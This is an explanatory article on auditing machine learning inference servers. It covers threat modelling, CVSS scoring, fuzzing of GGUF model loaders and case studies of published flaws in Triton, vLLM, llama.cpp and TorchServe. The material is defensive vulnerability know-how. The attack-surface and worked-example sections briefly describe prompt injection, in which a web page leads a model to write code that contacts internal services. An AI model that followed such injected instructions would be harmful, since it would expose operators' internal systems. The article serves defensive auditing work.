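# Security auditing of machine learning inference servers

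## What an inference server does and where it can be attacked

An inference server is software that loads a trained machine learning model and answers requests with the model's outputs. Widely used examples are NVIDIA Triton, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. A security audit of an inference server is a planned search for security flaws, with a defined scope, that ends in a report of findings. It examines the code around the model, which reads model files, parses requests, manages memory and exchanges data with other machines. Whether the model gives harmful or mistaken answers is mostly a separate matter.

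Organisations run inference servers because models are large and slow to load. The server loads the weights (the numbers that training produced) once, and many users share them. This lowers cost and waiting time, as *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes of vLLM. Sharing also means that the same program handles requests from strangers, often on expensive hardware and alongside other people's private text.

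Many of these servers are open to the whole internet. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach on 4 July 2026. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined a broader group of 63,243 public services, including chat front ends, and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network.

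### The path of a request

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an engine into a model loader, a request parser, a job manager, input and output processors, a resource manager and a hardware adapter. Projects name and divide these parts differently, but a request passes through much the same parts and order in all of them. Suppose a user sends a chat message with a link to a photograph.

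The message reaches the network front end, a web server that accepts requests over HTTP or gRPC (a protocol for calls between programs). The front end checks the caller's key, if the operator has set one, and picks a handler for the requested address. The request parser then converts the body of the message, usually JSON text, into the program's data types. It applies the chat template, a short script that normally comes with the model and arranges the conversation into the single string the model takes as input. It splits that string into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes. It also has to fetch the photograph from the link and decode it. All these steps happen before the model runs, and the sender controls almost all the data they handle.

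The scheduler decides which requests the hardware works on next. According to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*, each HTTP request is parsed in its own thread and then joins a queue. One other thread moves requests from the queue into free slots, and at each step it fills one batch with tokens from all the active slots. Requests from different people therefore go through the model together. Requests also share memory. A language model server keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that it reuses, sometimes across requests.

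The backend does the model's arithmetic. On a graphics processor (GPU), it does this by running kernels, which are small programs compiled for that chip. One popular language for writing kernels is also called Triton but is unrelated to NVIDIA's server.

The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The output parser turns the tokens back into text and looks for structure in it, such as a passage of reasoning or a tool call, which is the model's request to run another program with certain arguments. llama.cpp parses the answer while it is still streaming, so its parser has to handle incomplete tool calls. The front end sends the reply back piece by piece.

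### The path of a model file

The model loader usually reads a model file when the server starts, and how it does this depends on the file's format. GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, starts with a header that lists the number, shape and type of the tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) explains that the loader uses these values to decide how much memory to allocate and how far to read. If the loader does not check them against the file's actual length, a false value can make it access memory past the end of an allocated block.

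Other formats can run code during deserialization, the rebuilding of objects in memory from a stored or transmitted stream of bytes. Python's pickle format is one of these, so opening a pickle file from a stranger can run any code the stranger put in it. A downloaded model may also include a configuration file, a chat template and ordinary Python code, so checking only the weights leaves part of the package unaudited.

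Triton reads its models from a model repository, a directory tree on disk. Some of its backends execute code from the repository with whatever access to files, credentials and the network the server process has. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* make clear that Triton does not sandbox this code.

Some servers can load models while running. Triton loads models only at start-up by default, but an operator can let it poll the model repository for changes or accept load commands over the network. NVIDIA warns that either setting can lead to arbitrary code execution. Ollama's API includes handlers for uploading and creating models, so a person who can send prompts to such a server can often send it a model file too.

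### How the servers differ

Triton, which NVIDIA now calls Dynamo-Triton, serves many kinds of model. NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture* describes a core that routes each request to a scheduler for the chosen model and then to the backend for that model type: PyTorch, ONNX, TensorRT, plain Python and others. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, who attacked Triton for a hacking contest, write in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that the backends validate their inputs inconsistently as a result, so a check in one backend is no evidence of a check in another. Backends are also native libraries. In the search order that NVIDIA documented for an earlier release, Triton looks for the library first in the model's own directory, so permission to add a model is close to permission to add machine code.

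vLLM and SGLang are Python programs built to spread large language models over many GPUs. Python manages memory automatically, which removes a good many errors from the servers' own code, though not from the native libraries underneath. What an auditor has to look at instead is the traffic between processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes API servers that parse requests, engine cores that schedule them and one worker process for each GPU. A common setup with four GPUs has six processes. One with eight GPUs, which runs four copies of the engine side by side, has 17. Every API server in it connects to every engine core, which makes 16 links between those two layers alone. SGLang has a similar shape: SGLang's *Architecture Overview* puts the web server and tokenizer in a main process, and the scheduler and the conversion of tokens back to text in subprocesses. Each link carries messages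 that one process writes and another must decode.

llama.cpp is a C/C++ library with a small server attached, and people run it mostly on their own machines with model files they have downloaded. Its programmers allocate and free memory by hand, so a mistake in a size or in the order of two events can corrupt memory. Ollama wraps a friendlier program around such an engine. It is written in Go, a language with automatic memory management, but Ollama's *Development* guide notes that it also compiles in native code. Since version 0.30, which its developers announced in Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), it runs GGUF files through llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach chose the transitions from safe languages to native code as places to search, because one side may still be using an object that the other side has already freed.

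Ollama 0.30 builds from a specific version of llama.cpp, according to its build file in Gentoo, a Linux distribution. If an audit leads to a fix in llama.cpp, the fix therefore reaches Ollama's users only when Ollama moves to a newer version of llama.cpp.

### Who can supply input

A server's attack surface is every place where an attacker can supply input. Six parties can supply input, and one person may act as several of them.

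The API client is anyone who can send a request. Besides prompts, a client controls links to media, sampling settings and sometimes raw arrays of numbers. vLLM's *Security* guide describes an array of a few hundred bytes that can expand into hundreds of gigabytes of memory if the operator switches off the limit. An API key may not protect the whole front end. vLLM's key protects only the addresses under certain prefixes, and others on the same port, including one that runs the model and one that replaces its weights, can be used without a key.

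The model supplier is whoever made or altered the files the server loads. This could be a large laboratory, a hobbyist who compressed the laboratory's model for home use, or someone who broke into either one's account.

Plugin authors write extension code, which is code added to the server's core: backends, plugins, output parsers and code shipped with a model. Extension code generally runs with the server's permissions. In vLLM, an endpoint plugin adds new web addresses to the server and can silently replace a core address with its own version. vLLM therefore loads endpoint plugins only when the operator names them, but loads all other installed plugins by default.

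An attacker who has taken over another machine in the cluster can also send hostile input from it. vLLM relies on the distributed mode of PyTorch, a machine learning library. This mode sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. PyTorch can open a port on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single computer. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo, its system for serving models across many machines, require that untrusted clients never reach the three internal channels.

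A user with no special access can attack others who share the server's memory and hardware. If the KV cache already holds the opening of a prompt, the first word of the answer comes back sooner, so a patient user can test guesses about what somebody else has typed by timing responses. vLLM can keep cached results separate using a secret value called a salt, but operators have to turn this on, and it makes the cache less efficient.

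The last attack surface is the model's output. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describe models as operations that mix trustworthy and untrustworthy inputs. A web page or document in the prompt may contain instructions that steer the model, a technique called prompt injection. The resulting text goes straight to the output parser and perhaps to a tool. For example, vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model in a container. By default, the container has no network isolation and may be able to reach internal services.

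On a personal computer, Ibrahim and colleagues also consider an ordinary program running under the same user account, such as an editor plugin, which might read prompts left in memory or on disk. Such a program might also be able to write to the server's files. vLLM loads its cache files without verifying their integrity, and some are in formats that can execute code.

### Classes of flaw

Nearly all the flaws in this report belong to one of nine classes.

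| Class | What goes wrong | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | The server rebuilds objects from an attacker's bytes in a format that can run code, such as pickle. | Model loader, messages between processes, cache files |
| Memory corruption | Native code reads or writes outside a block of memory, or uses the block after freeing it. | GGUF loader, native backends, media decoders |
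| Command or code injection | The server puts an attacker's text into a command or program and then runs it. | Backend start-up, tools |
| Path traversal and file overwrite | A crafted file name leads the server to read or write outside the intended directory. | Model downloads and uploads |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that the attacker chose and could not reach directly. | Links to images, audio and video |
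| Missing authentication | The server performs a sensitive action for anyone who can connect. | Control addresses, internal ports |
| Template injection | The server evaluates a template that an attacker wrote, and expressions in it run as code. | Chat templates |
| Resource exhaustion | A cheap request uses up memory, processor time, disk or bandwidth. | Request parser, media decoders |
| Leakage between requests | One user learns something about another user's prompts or answers. | KV cache, saved conversations |

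Remote code execution means that an attacker on the network can run commands of their choice on the server. It is not in the table because it is an outcome that deserialization, memory corruption, injection and file overwriting can all lead to.

Little of this is unique to machine learning. Wang and colleagues sorted 529 published flaws from 77 projects related to large language models and judged 81.5% of them to be traditional ones, such as broken access control. The other 98 depended on something specific to language models. Of these, 54 came from careless handling of resources such as model files and prompt templates, most often unsafe deserialization during model loading, and 24 came from failure to check model output. The sample includes vector databases, training tools and chat applications as well as servers, so the proportions for inference servers alone may differ.

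### CVE and CVSS

Reports identify a published flaw by its number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Each CVE number includes a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2025-23316 is a command injection flaw in Triton. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the software's maker need not be one of them. When Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers of llama.cpp, the security company VulnCheck issued the numbers for their findings.

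CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage follows to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends on factors such as whether the attacker can work over the network or needs local access, and whether the attack requires an account or some action by a victim. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical, so the Triton flaw, at 9.8, is critical.

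A flaw's CVSS score depends on the version of CVSS used. Two llama.cpp flaws that Tokarev and Itach reported score 9.2 (critical) under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 (high) under CVSS 3.1. The base score also doesn't account for the particular installation, so a flaw gets the same score whether the server is behind a strict gateway or open to the internet.

CVE counts are a poor guide to which server is safest, because they rise when people look for bugs. Wang and colleagues attributed only 21 flaws to the nine model-serving projects in their sample. According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to Triton and a related product before the hacking contest and found more than 20 bugs internally. They report that the company published 17 CVEs in August 2025 and five more in September. Project rules also affect the count. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* excludes server bugs that cause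 only denial of service, so a crash that gets a CVE in one project may be an ordinary bug report in another.

### Four ways to audit, and four disputes

Auditors usually combine four methods. In threat modelling, they write down what the server must protect, from whom, and which parties and inputs its operators trust. They also mark the trust boundaries, where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. In fuzzing, they run a program on many generated inputs, such as damaged model files, and watch for failures. They examine the server's source code by hand and with static analysis, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. The fourth method, extension code review, applies the same checks to the backends, plugins and model scripts that operators add to the core.

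Practitioners disagree about how far a server's developers are responsible for malicious model files. The maintainers of llama.cpp tell users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, but researchers still report flaws in model loaders as vulnerabilities in the server. Practitioners also disagree about traffic inside the cluster. The developers of vLLM expect operators to protect it with a firewall, while some auditors want the server itself to treat it as hostile.

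The other two disputes concern evidence. The first is whether tests that look for crashes can find leaks between users at all. Ibrahim and colleagues fuzzed a GGUF parser more than 12 million times without a crash, yet in the same study they found that one llama.cpp client could restore another's saved conversation. Auditors also disagree about how much a finished audit proves about the server, because each method reaches only some of the code and some of the parties.

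## Threat modelling: deciding first who is trusted with what

A server's behaviour is a security flaw only if it breaks a rule about who may do what. Triton, for example, can run Python code that arrives with a model. This is useful to an administrator, but it gives strangers control of the machine if they can load models too. Auditors therefore have good reason to write down the rules before they look for bugs.

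In September 2023, a member of the bug-hunting community huntr reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Triton inference server. A request to load a model could include a file name that pointed outside the model directory, so the sender could overwrite any file on the server. The flaw mattered only if the operator had set Triton to accept load commands over the network. NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.40, but researchers at the security company Protect AI noticed that an attacker did not need the flaw. In that mode, the load command accepts a whole model, including Python code, so anyone who can send the command can run code on a fully patched server. Security therefore depended on who could send load commands, which the fix did not change. NVIDIA wrote a guide to secure deployment in response.

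### The procedure

STRIDE is the best-known method of threat modelling. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023) credits it to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. Microsoft introduced the method for its own developers.

Auditors start by drawing a data flow diagram. As *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) explains, the diagram has four kinds of symbol: external entities such as users, processes such as a request parser, data stores such as a model directory, and the data flows that connect them. Auditors then mark the trust boundaries on it.

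Auditors next list the attackers and specify what each one can do. Ibrahim and colleagues used three in their study of local servers: a program running under the same user account, a client with a valid key who can only send requests, and someone who supplies damaged model files. None of them controls the operating system. An attacker who did could read every prompt anyway, so testing against one would reveal little about the server.

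At each boundary, the auditors ask what could go wrong, using STRIDE as a checklist. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, each of which endangers one security property.

| Threat | Property at risk | Example in an inference server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A client sends requests under another user's name. |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder replaces the weights on shared storage. |
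| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Somebody loads a model and the server keeps no record of who did it. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One user works out another's prompt from the KV cache. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A small request fills the server's memory. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A client who may only send prompts runs commands on the machine. |

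The examples for each STRIDE category have to fit the system being audited. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), which applies STRIDE to language models, defines information disclosure as extracting sensitive data that the model memorised or can look up. An auditor who used that definition for a server might overlook leaks through the KV cache.

Teams can apply the checklist to each part of the diagram, or to each exchange between two parts. There is little evidence on which works better. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), participants analysed a home monitoring system with one version or the other, and the researchers checked how many of the reported threats were correct. They did not count the threats participants missed, the number an auditor would most want to know.

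The resulting list is usually too long to test in full, so the auditors rank it. Korczynski and Korczynski (2025) scored the findings in *Kubeflow Security Audit* on a scale that also works for threats. They gave each finding 1 to 5 points for exposure (how open it is to attackers) and 1 to 5 for impact (how much power it gives them), then added the two. A flaw that only trusted users can reach gets 1 for exposure, and a flaw in a core component that always handles untrusted input gets 5. A total of 10 is critical, 8 or 9 high, 6 or 7 moderate, 4 or 5 low, and anything less informational.

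Some teams set priorities before they search for threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares ordinary STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts consider only threats to their most important objectives. They also skip any part of the system that they assume an existing defence protects. This saves work, but it is risky for inference servers, where the assumed defence is often a firewall that somebody else has to configure.

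Finally, the auditors choose a test for each threat near the top of the list. Ibrahim and colleagues fuzzed the GGUF parser because the attacker in that case supplied bad files. To look for prompts left in memory or on disk, they planted a random marker in each prompt and searched for it afterwards. To test for attacks by one client on another, they sent requests as both clients, and only this test could have found the flaw in saved conversations.

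### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a chat service on vLLM across several machines. A reverse proxy accepts outside connections and forwards them to the API servers. Other machines on an internal network run the model and read its weights from shared storage. Customers have API keys and can attach links to images. While the server is running, administrators can load LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model. The model can read web pages and run code in a container.

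| Boundary | Attacker | Possible flaw | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet to API server | Anyone without a key | The proxy forwards an address that the key does not protect, such as the one that pauses the model. | List every address on the running server and request each one through the proxy without a key. |
| Customer's request to scheduler | Customer | One request asks for thousands of answers and exhausts memory. | Send requests at and just above each limit while measuring memory. |
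| API server to internal services | Customer | The server follows an image link to an internal address. | Set up a harmless internal listener and submit links that lead to it directly and through a redirect. |
| Administrator to running model | Customer | A customer's key also permits loading a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's behaviour. | Try to load an adapter with an ordinary customer's key. |
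| Shared storage to model loader | Anyone who can write to the storage | A damaged or replaced file corrupts memory or runs code. | Fuzz the loader, and check which accounts can write to the storage. |
| Machine to machine | Intruder on another machine | An internal port accepts messages from any sender. | Scan every machine from outside the internal network, then read the code that decodes the messages. |
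| Customer to customer | Another customer | Response times reveal that a prompt is already in the cache. | Use two accounts and compare times for prompts that are and are not in the cache. |
| Model output to code tool | Author of a web page | Instructions on the page lead the model to write code that contacts internal services. | Plant such a page and record the container's network connections. |

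Most of these rows come from features that vLLM's guide warns about. For instance, the API key check does not distinguish customers from administrators, so the guide advises operators to restrict adapter loading at the proxy. The guide also suggests lowering the limit on answers per request from the default of 16,384 to 64 or 128 for public services.

vLLM has had the flaw described in the row on image links. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, a client could give the server a link to an internal address and the server would connect to it. The risk is much greater in clusters, where the server can reach the management interfaces of other services. Operators can now give vLLM a list of permitted domains and stop it from following redirects.

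On Korczynski and Korczynski's scale, the image link might get 3 for exposure, because only customers can send one, and 4 for impact, for a moderate total of 7. An internal port that lets a sender run code gets 5 for impact. If the company has isolated its internal network, as vLLM's developers require, exposure is 1 and the total is a moderate 6. If a firewall rule is missing and the whole internet can connect, exposure is 5 and the total is 10. The port scan should come first because it takes little time and its result determines how urgently somebody needs to read the code behind the port.

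### The Kubeflow audit

Kubeflow is a family of open-source projects for machine learning on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. In August and September 2025, Adam and David Korczynski of the security company Ada Logics audited six of them: Pipelines, Katib, Model Registry, Notebooks, Spark Operator and Trainer. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for the work. None of the six is an inference server, but Model Registry stores models that production servers may later download.

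The auditors' threat model lists eight kinds of actor and a level of trust for each, with high trust for cluster administrators and low trust for ordinary cluster users. The auditors gave little weight to attacks that need an administrator's rights, since an administrator has almost nothing more to gain. They also drew attention to people who can write to the cloud storage that Kubeflow reads, who may have no account on the cluster even though it processes their files.

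The audit produced 14 findings: three critical, seven moderate, two low and two informational. Two of the critical findings were in the systems that automatically build and test new code. In Pipelines, the name of an outside contributor's branch went straight into a shell command. In Trainer, a contributor's code ran with access to a secret token. The auditors had included outside contributors in their list of actors, but their threat models of the individual projects focused on running systems and so didn't cover these flaws.

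The third critical finding concerned Katib and Notebooks. Code meant to authenticate users only checked that the request had a header containing a user name, so anyone able to reach the service could claim to be any user. The auditors recommended checking a secret, such as a token. They found the problem too late to assess it and warned that its severity could change a great deal. The same code may be safe if a gateway in front of the service always sets the header itself and nobody can bypass the gateway.

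Two moderate findings were in KServe, a model-serving system for Kubernetes whose repository was not on the audit's scope list. One was server-side request forgery, because KServe's downloader would fetch a model from any web address it received. For a similar flaw in Pipelines, the auditors recommended a list of trusted domains and a block on private addresses, with a new check after every redirect. The other was path traversal. Google's cloud storage allows a file name to contain the characters that mean "parent directory". KServe added the name to the path of its model directory without checking where the result pointed, then deleted any file already there and wrote the new one. The auditors found this by reading the code and confirmed it with a small test program. The fix is to work out the full path before changing any files and reject it if it is outside the model directory.

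Files from cloud storage enter the serving system through KServe's download code, so a scope based on data flows would have included that code from the start. The actual scope was a list of repositories, which is easier to agree on in a contract but can leave out part of a data flow.

The auditors also set up continuous fuzzing for four of the six projects and judged that the other two would not benefit. The fuzzer for Model Registry soon found three crashes in a third-party library. A Go program cannot recover from this kind of crash, so an attacker who could trigger it could shut the service down. But only trusted people supply the input that causes these crashes, so the auditors rated them informational. They reported a similar problem with Gosec, a static analysis tool that raises false alarms because it does not account for Kubeflow's threat model.

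### Cyera's audit of llama.cpp

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, used a much narrower threat model in 2026. They chose three boundaries in llama.cpp: the link between Android apps and the native library, the handling of HTTP requests while the server loads and unloads its model, and the reading of GGUF headers. They found ten flaws there, which is a good result for a small search area. It does not show that these were the weakest parts of llama.cpp, because they did not examine the rest in the same way.

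One of the most serious flaws came from a memory-saving feature in llama.cpp's server, which can unload its model after a set time without requests. Tokarev and Itach wrote down the normal sequence of events for one request. They then placed the unloading thread's steps beside it on a timeline and looked for an order in which one thread would free something the other still needed.

They found a bug in how the server frees an idle model. The thread handling a request checks that the server is awake and releases its lock. While that thread reads a long message, the main thread may treat the server as idle and free the model. The first thread then looks up the model's vocabulary in memory that has already been freed. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in a running program, confirmed the bug. The fix is to clear the old reference to the vocabulary and keep the model locked in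 place until the server has finished with it.

Tokarev and Itach could influence what the server read from the freed memory in about one in 100 attempts, but they did not develop this into a complete takeover. The maintainers closed the report without a fix. When Tokarev and Itach checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws they had found remained, including this one, so they published their own patches.

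### How assumptions about deployment change severity

The idle-server flaw is rated critical under CVSS 4.0, but according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, it does not affect servers that leave the idle option off. Two older cases show how much judgements of the same code can differ.

The first is CVE-2024-0087, which affected Triton versions 22.09 to 24.03. Triton let clients change its log settings over the network, including the location of the log file. As Lawliet and Peng explain in *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server*, a client could choose any location, and Triton would then write log lines there that contained text from the client's requests. If the chosen file was a script that the system later ran, the client's text could run as commands. The root cause was that the server let a network client make a choice that belongs to the administrator. The safe design is to fix the log's location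 when the server starts.

NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0, assuming that an attacker needs high privileges but that the damage can spread beyond Triton (MITRE, *CVE-2024-0087*, 2024). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 8.8, assuming that low privileges are enough and the damage stays within the server (vuln.today, *Triton Inference Server CVE-2024-0087*, 2024). Cybersecurity Help also assumed high privileges, and rated the flaw low (*Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server*, 2024). Lawliet and Peng described it as exploitable before any authentication. With that assumption and no other change, the national database's score would have been 9.8.

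An auditor who knows the installation can tell which of these ratings applies. NVIDIA's assumption about privileges is right where only administrators can reach the log settings, while Lawliet and Peng are right where the port is open and nothing checks who is calling.

The second case is TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models. Its documentation stated that by default only programs on the same computer could reach its management interface, which was used to add models. In 2023 Oligo Security found that the default settings in both the installation guide and the official container image opened the interface to every network address. The interface did not check who was calling it, and by default it would download a model from any web address. Models could contain code, so a stranger could make the server fetch and run a program. The researchers also found unsafe deserialization in the code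 that read a model's settings file, and they counted tens of thousands of exposed addresses. The advisory for the download flaw, OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023), has a severity score of 10.0.

Meta changed the default address of TorchServe's management interface in October 2023, but version 0.8.2 only added a warning about the download flaw. When the consulting firm Kroll examined TorchServe in 2024, the gRPC version of the interface was still open to the network, and the developers closed it in version 0.11.0. Version 0.11.1, released in July 2024, required a token by default and downloaded models only from sources the operator had listed.

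Kroll's researchers wrote that the missing authentication and the ability to run code were "hard to classify" as vulnerabilities, because TorchServe was designed that way. They also explained that the design was fragile because models need expensive hardware and so often run on a different machine from the application that uses them, which gives a developer who wants the two to communicate a strong reason to open the interface. Kroll's view is reasonable for an operator who opened the interface deliberately, but it does not excuse the default settings, because TorchServe's developers had stated in writing that the interface was closed.

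### What a threat model can miss

The method's most obvious weakness is that a diagram drawn from documentation can be wrong. An auditor who relied on TorchServe's documentation would have wrongly shown the management interface as reachable only from the machine itself. llama.cpp is a less obvious case. Its developers describe a server in which requests join a queue, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) lists six web addresses that bypass the queue and use the model's vocabulary directly. The idle-server flaw affects all six. Auditors can reduce this risk by listing the running program's open ports and web addresses before they read any description of it.

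Even with an accurate diagram, people overlook threats. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* cites research in which STRIDE produced fairly few false threats but missed a fairly large share of real ones. That research did not concern inference servers, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results for them. Some omissions result from a method's assumptions. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones and treats all traffic within a zone as secure. On an inference server, this rule could exclude attacks between customers, because their requests share one process and one cache.

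A threat model also goes out of date. The developers of llama.cpp added the idle option in December 2025, so an auditor writing a threat model that November would have had no reason to mention it. The vLLM 0.26.0 guide describes an optional gRPC port through which a caller could generate text without a key. According to the current guide, a caller can also use that port to pause the model and start certain updates to its weights. An auditor who had considered only the risk of stolen computing time would now have to rank the port much higher.

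The most contentious problem is that whoever draws the boundary can decide that a flaw does not count as a vulnerability. In January 2026 the maintainers of llama.cpp merged a change to their security policy titled "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The policy now lists the directories in which a flaw counts as a vulnerability. It excludes the server's web interface, experimental features and anything the maintainers do not recommend for untrusted environments. It also makes users responsible for isolating tenants from one another. The maintainers are volunteers who have to limit their work, and they still accept excluded problems as ordinary bug reports, but those problems are just as dangerous to users who have not read the policy.

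Defenders of threat modelling can reply that a written boundary at least lets other people see what it leaves out. Anyone can read llama.cpp's list and decide to audit the excluded parts. Korczynski and Korczynski printed their scope, so a reader can see that it omits KServe, which may need its own audit. Oligo Security could call TorchServe's default address a mistake because the documentation stated what it should have been.

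This only helps if somebody compares the document with the program. Kroll's researchers suggest that operators automate the comparison by writing a test that tries to reach the management interface from outside and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

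## Fuzzing model files and their parsers

If a threat model establishes that strangers may supply model files, auditors still need to find out what the loader does with a bad one. There are too many possible bad files to write by hand, so auditors use a fuzzer to generate millions of them.

### The case for starting with model files

Advocates of fuzzing argue that it suits model loaders unusually well. Model files are large and contain many sizes that the loader has to check. The formats are new and still changing, and much of the code that reads them is written in C or C++, which don't manage memory automatically. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz concluded from their attacks on Ollama and Triton that formats changing this fast need continuous fuzzing. Their company sells fuzzing services and training, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the history of the GGUF loader supports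 it.

In January 2024 the data company Databricks reported six flaws in that loader. As Archibald explains in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the code used counts, string lengths and type numbers from the file with almost no checks. To store a string, for instance, it reserved the stated length plus one byte. Adding one to the largest number that 64 bits can hold gives zero, so the loader could reserve a tiny block and then copy a long string into it. The developers merged fixes six days after hearing of the flaws. Talos (2024), Cisco's security research group, reported an overflow through the field for a tensor's dimensions. Talos separately reported that the loader multiplied the tensor count by 88, the number of bytes it needed to describe each tensor, without checking that the result fitted.

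NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* records another integer overflow in the function that reads GGUF files, and GitHub's *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8* traces it to the running total of tensor sizes. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes a further overflow in the same function that bypasses the 2025 fix. The loader allocated too small a buffer and wrote at least 528 bytes past its end. The release notes for the fixed build, NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8146*, list overflow checks in several functions, comparisons with the file's size and a new test for this overflow.

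Each repair fixed the reported calculation but left a similar one nearby unfixed. A fuzzer that runs on every new build tests every calculation it can reach, not only the one last reported. Each failure also comes with the file that caused it, so a developer can reproduce the problem without first having to be convinced that the code is wrong.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

An auditor begins with a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test. In Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that fuzzes model loaders, the harness calls the function that opens a GGUF file. The auditor compiles the harness and llama.cpp with settings that insert counters throughout the code. After each run, the counters show which parts of the program were executed.

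The fuzzer also needs seeds, which are sample files to start from. Crucible generates 50 with different structures. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, replacing a number with zero or the largest possible value, repeating a stretch of bytes, or joining parts of two files. It then runs the harness on the result and reads the counters. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it for further mutation. It discards most other inputs and repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

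This feedback greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a flaw. Suppose a flaw lies behind four checks, and a random mutation passes each check one time in 1,000. Passing all four at once would take about a trillion attempts. A fuzzer that saves its progress after each check needs about 4,000 if it always builds on its best file, and somewhat more in practice because it also mutates other files. AFL++ and libFuzzer are two widely used fuzzers that work this way, and Crucible supports both.

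The fuzzer must also recognise failures. Crashes are easy to spot, but many memory errors don't cause one. A program that reads past the end of a memory block may just read the adjacent data and keep running. Bleeding Llama, a flaw in Ollama's GGUF loader, was this kind of error. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), it could let a stranger extract the server process's entire memory and probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1.

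Auditors therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks while the program runs. AddressSanitizer surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program if the program touches one or uses a block after freeing it. Talos's report on the tensor-count flaw includes AddressSanitizer's output, which gives the type of error, the size of the bad write and the chain of function calls that led to it. Other sanitizers detect other errors, such as undefined arithmetic or reads of uninitialized memory.

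The last step is triage. One flaw can produce thousands of files that crash the parser, so the auditor groups crashes by the function calls that led to them and cuts each file down to the smallest version that still causes the crash. The auditor then replays that file on an ordinary build and finds the root cause. After that, the auditor uses the threat model to determine whether an attacker could supply such a file and gain anything by it.

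### What a model format needs

Random changes work poorly on GGUF because its parts depend on one another. Crucible's *GGUF Format* describes the layout. A 24-byte header holds the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, each with a name, a type and a value. The tensor descriptions come next, each with a name, dimensions, a type and an offset, which is the position of the tensor's weights in the data section. The weights come last, after some padding.

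Inserting one byte into a name shifts everything after it. The loader then reads the wrong bytes as the next length and usually rejects the file, so the fuzzer rarely tests the code that runs later. A structure-aware mutator avoids this by splitting the file into fields, changing one field and recalculating the lengths and offsets that depend on it. It should sometimes leave a length or offset wrong deliberately, to test the loader's consistency checks.

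Seed files also have to be small. Real models run to many gigabytes, and a fuzzer reading one on every run would make almost no progress. Small models are surprisingly hard to build if they have to run as well as open. Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution* describes how researchers at the security company Sonar spent quite some time on a test model because all its metadata and tensors had to be consistent. The finished file was only a few kilobytes, and Ollama could run it.

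A third problem is that a fuzzer may not get past the parser. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, fuzzes llama.cpp continuously and publishes reports on how much code each harness reaches. One report, *Fuzz introspector* (2025), lists 6,087 call sites that one llama.cpp harness could in principle reach. The fuzzer missed 5,987 of them, and the report attributes 5,958 of those to a single obstacle, the call that parses the GGUF file. That harness could reveal almost nothing about the code behind the parser, however long it ran.

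High percentages can mislead too. In *Fuzz introspector* (2026), the harness for llama.cpp's chat templates has covered 70.59% of the functions it can reach, but it can reach only 17. An auditor needs to know what a coverage figure is a percentage of.

Some flaws lie well past the header. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes one in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments the model uses. Before copying a fragment, the code checked that it would fit in the available space, but the check converted the fragment's length to a 32-bit signed number, and a very large length could become negative. A negative length is always smaller than the available space, so the check passed and the code copied the full original length. Comparing the lengths without converting them to a smaller type fixes the flaw. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* includes a harness that loads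 only the vocabulary, which lets a fuzzer reach such code quickly.

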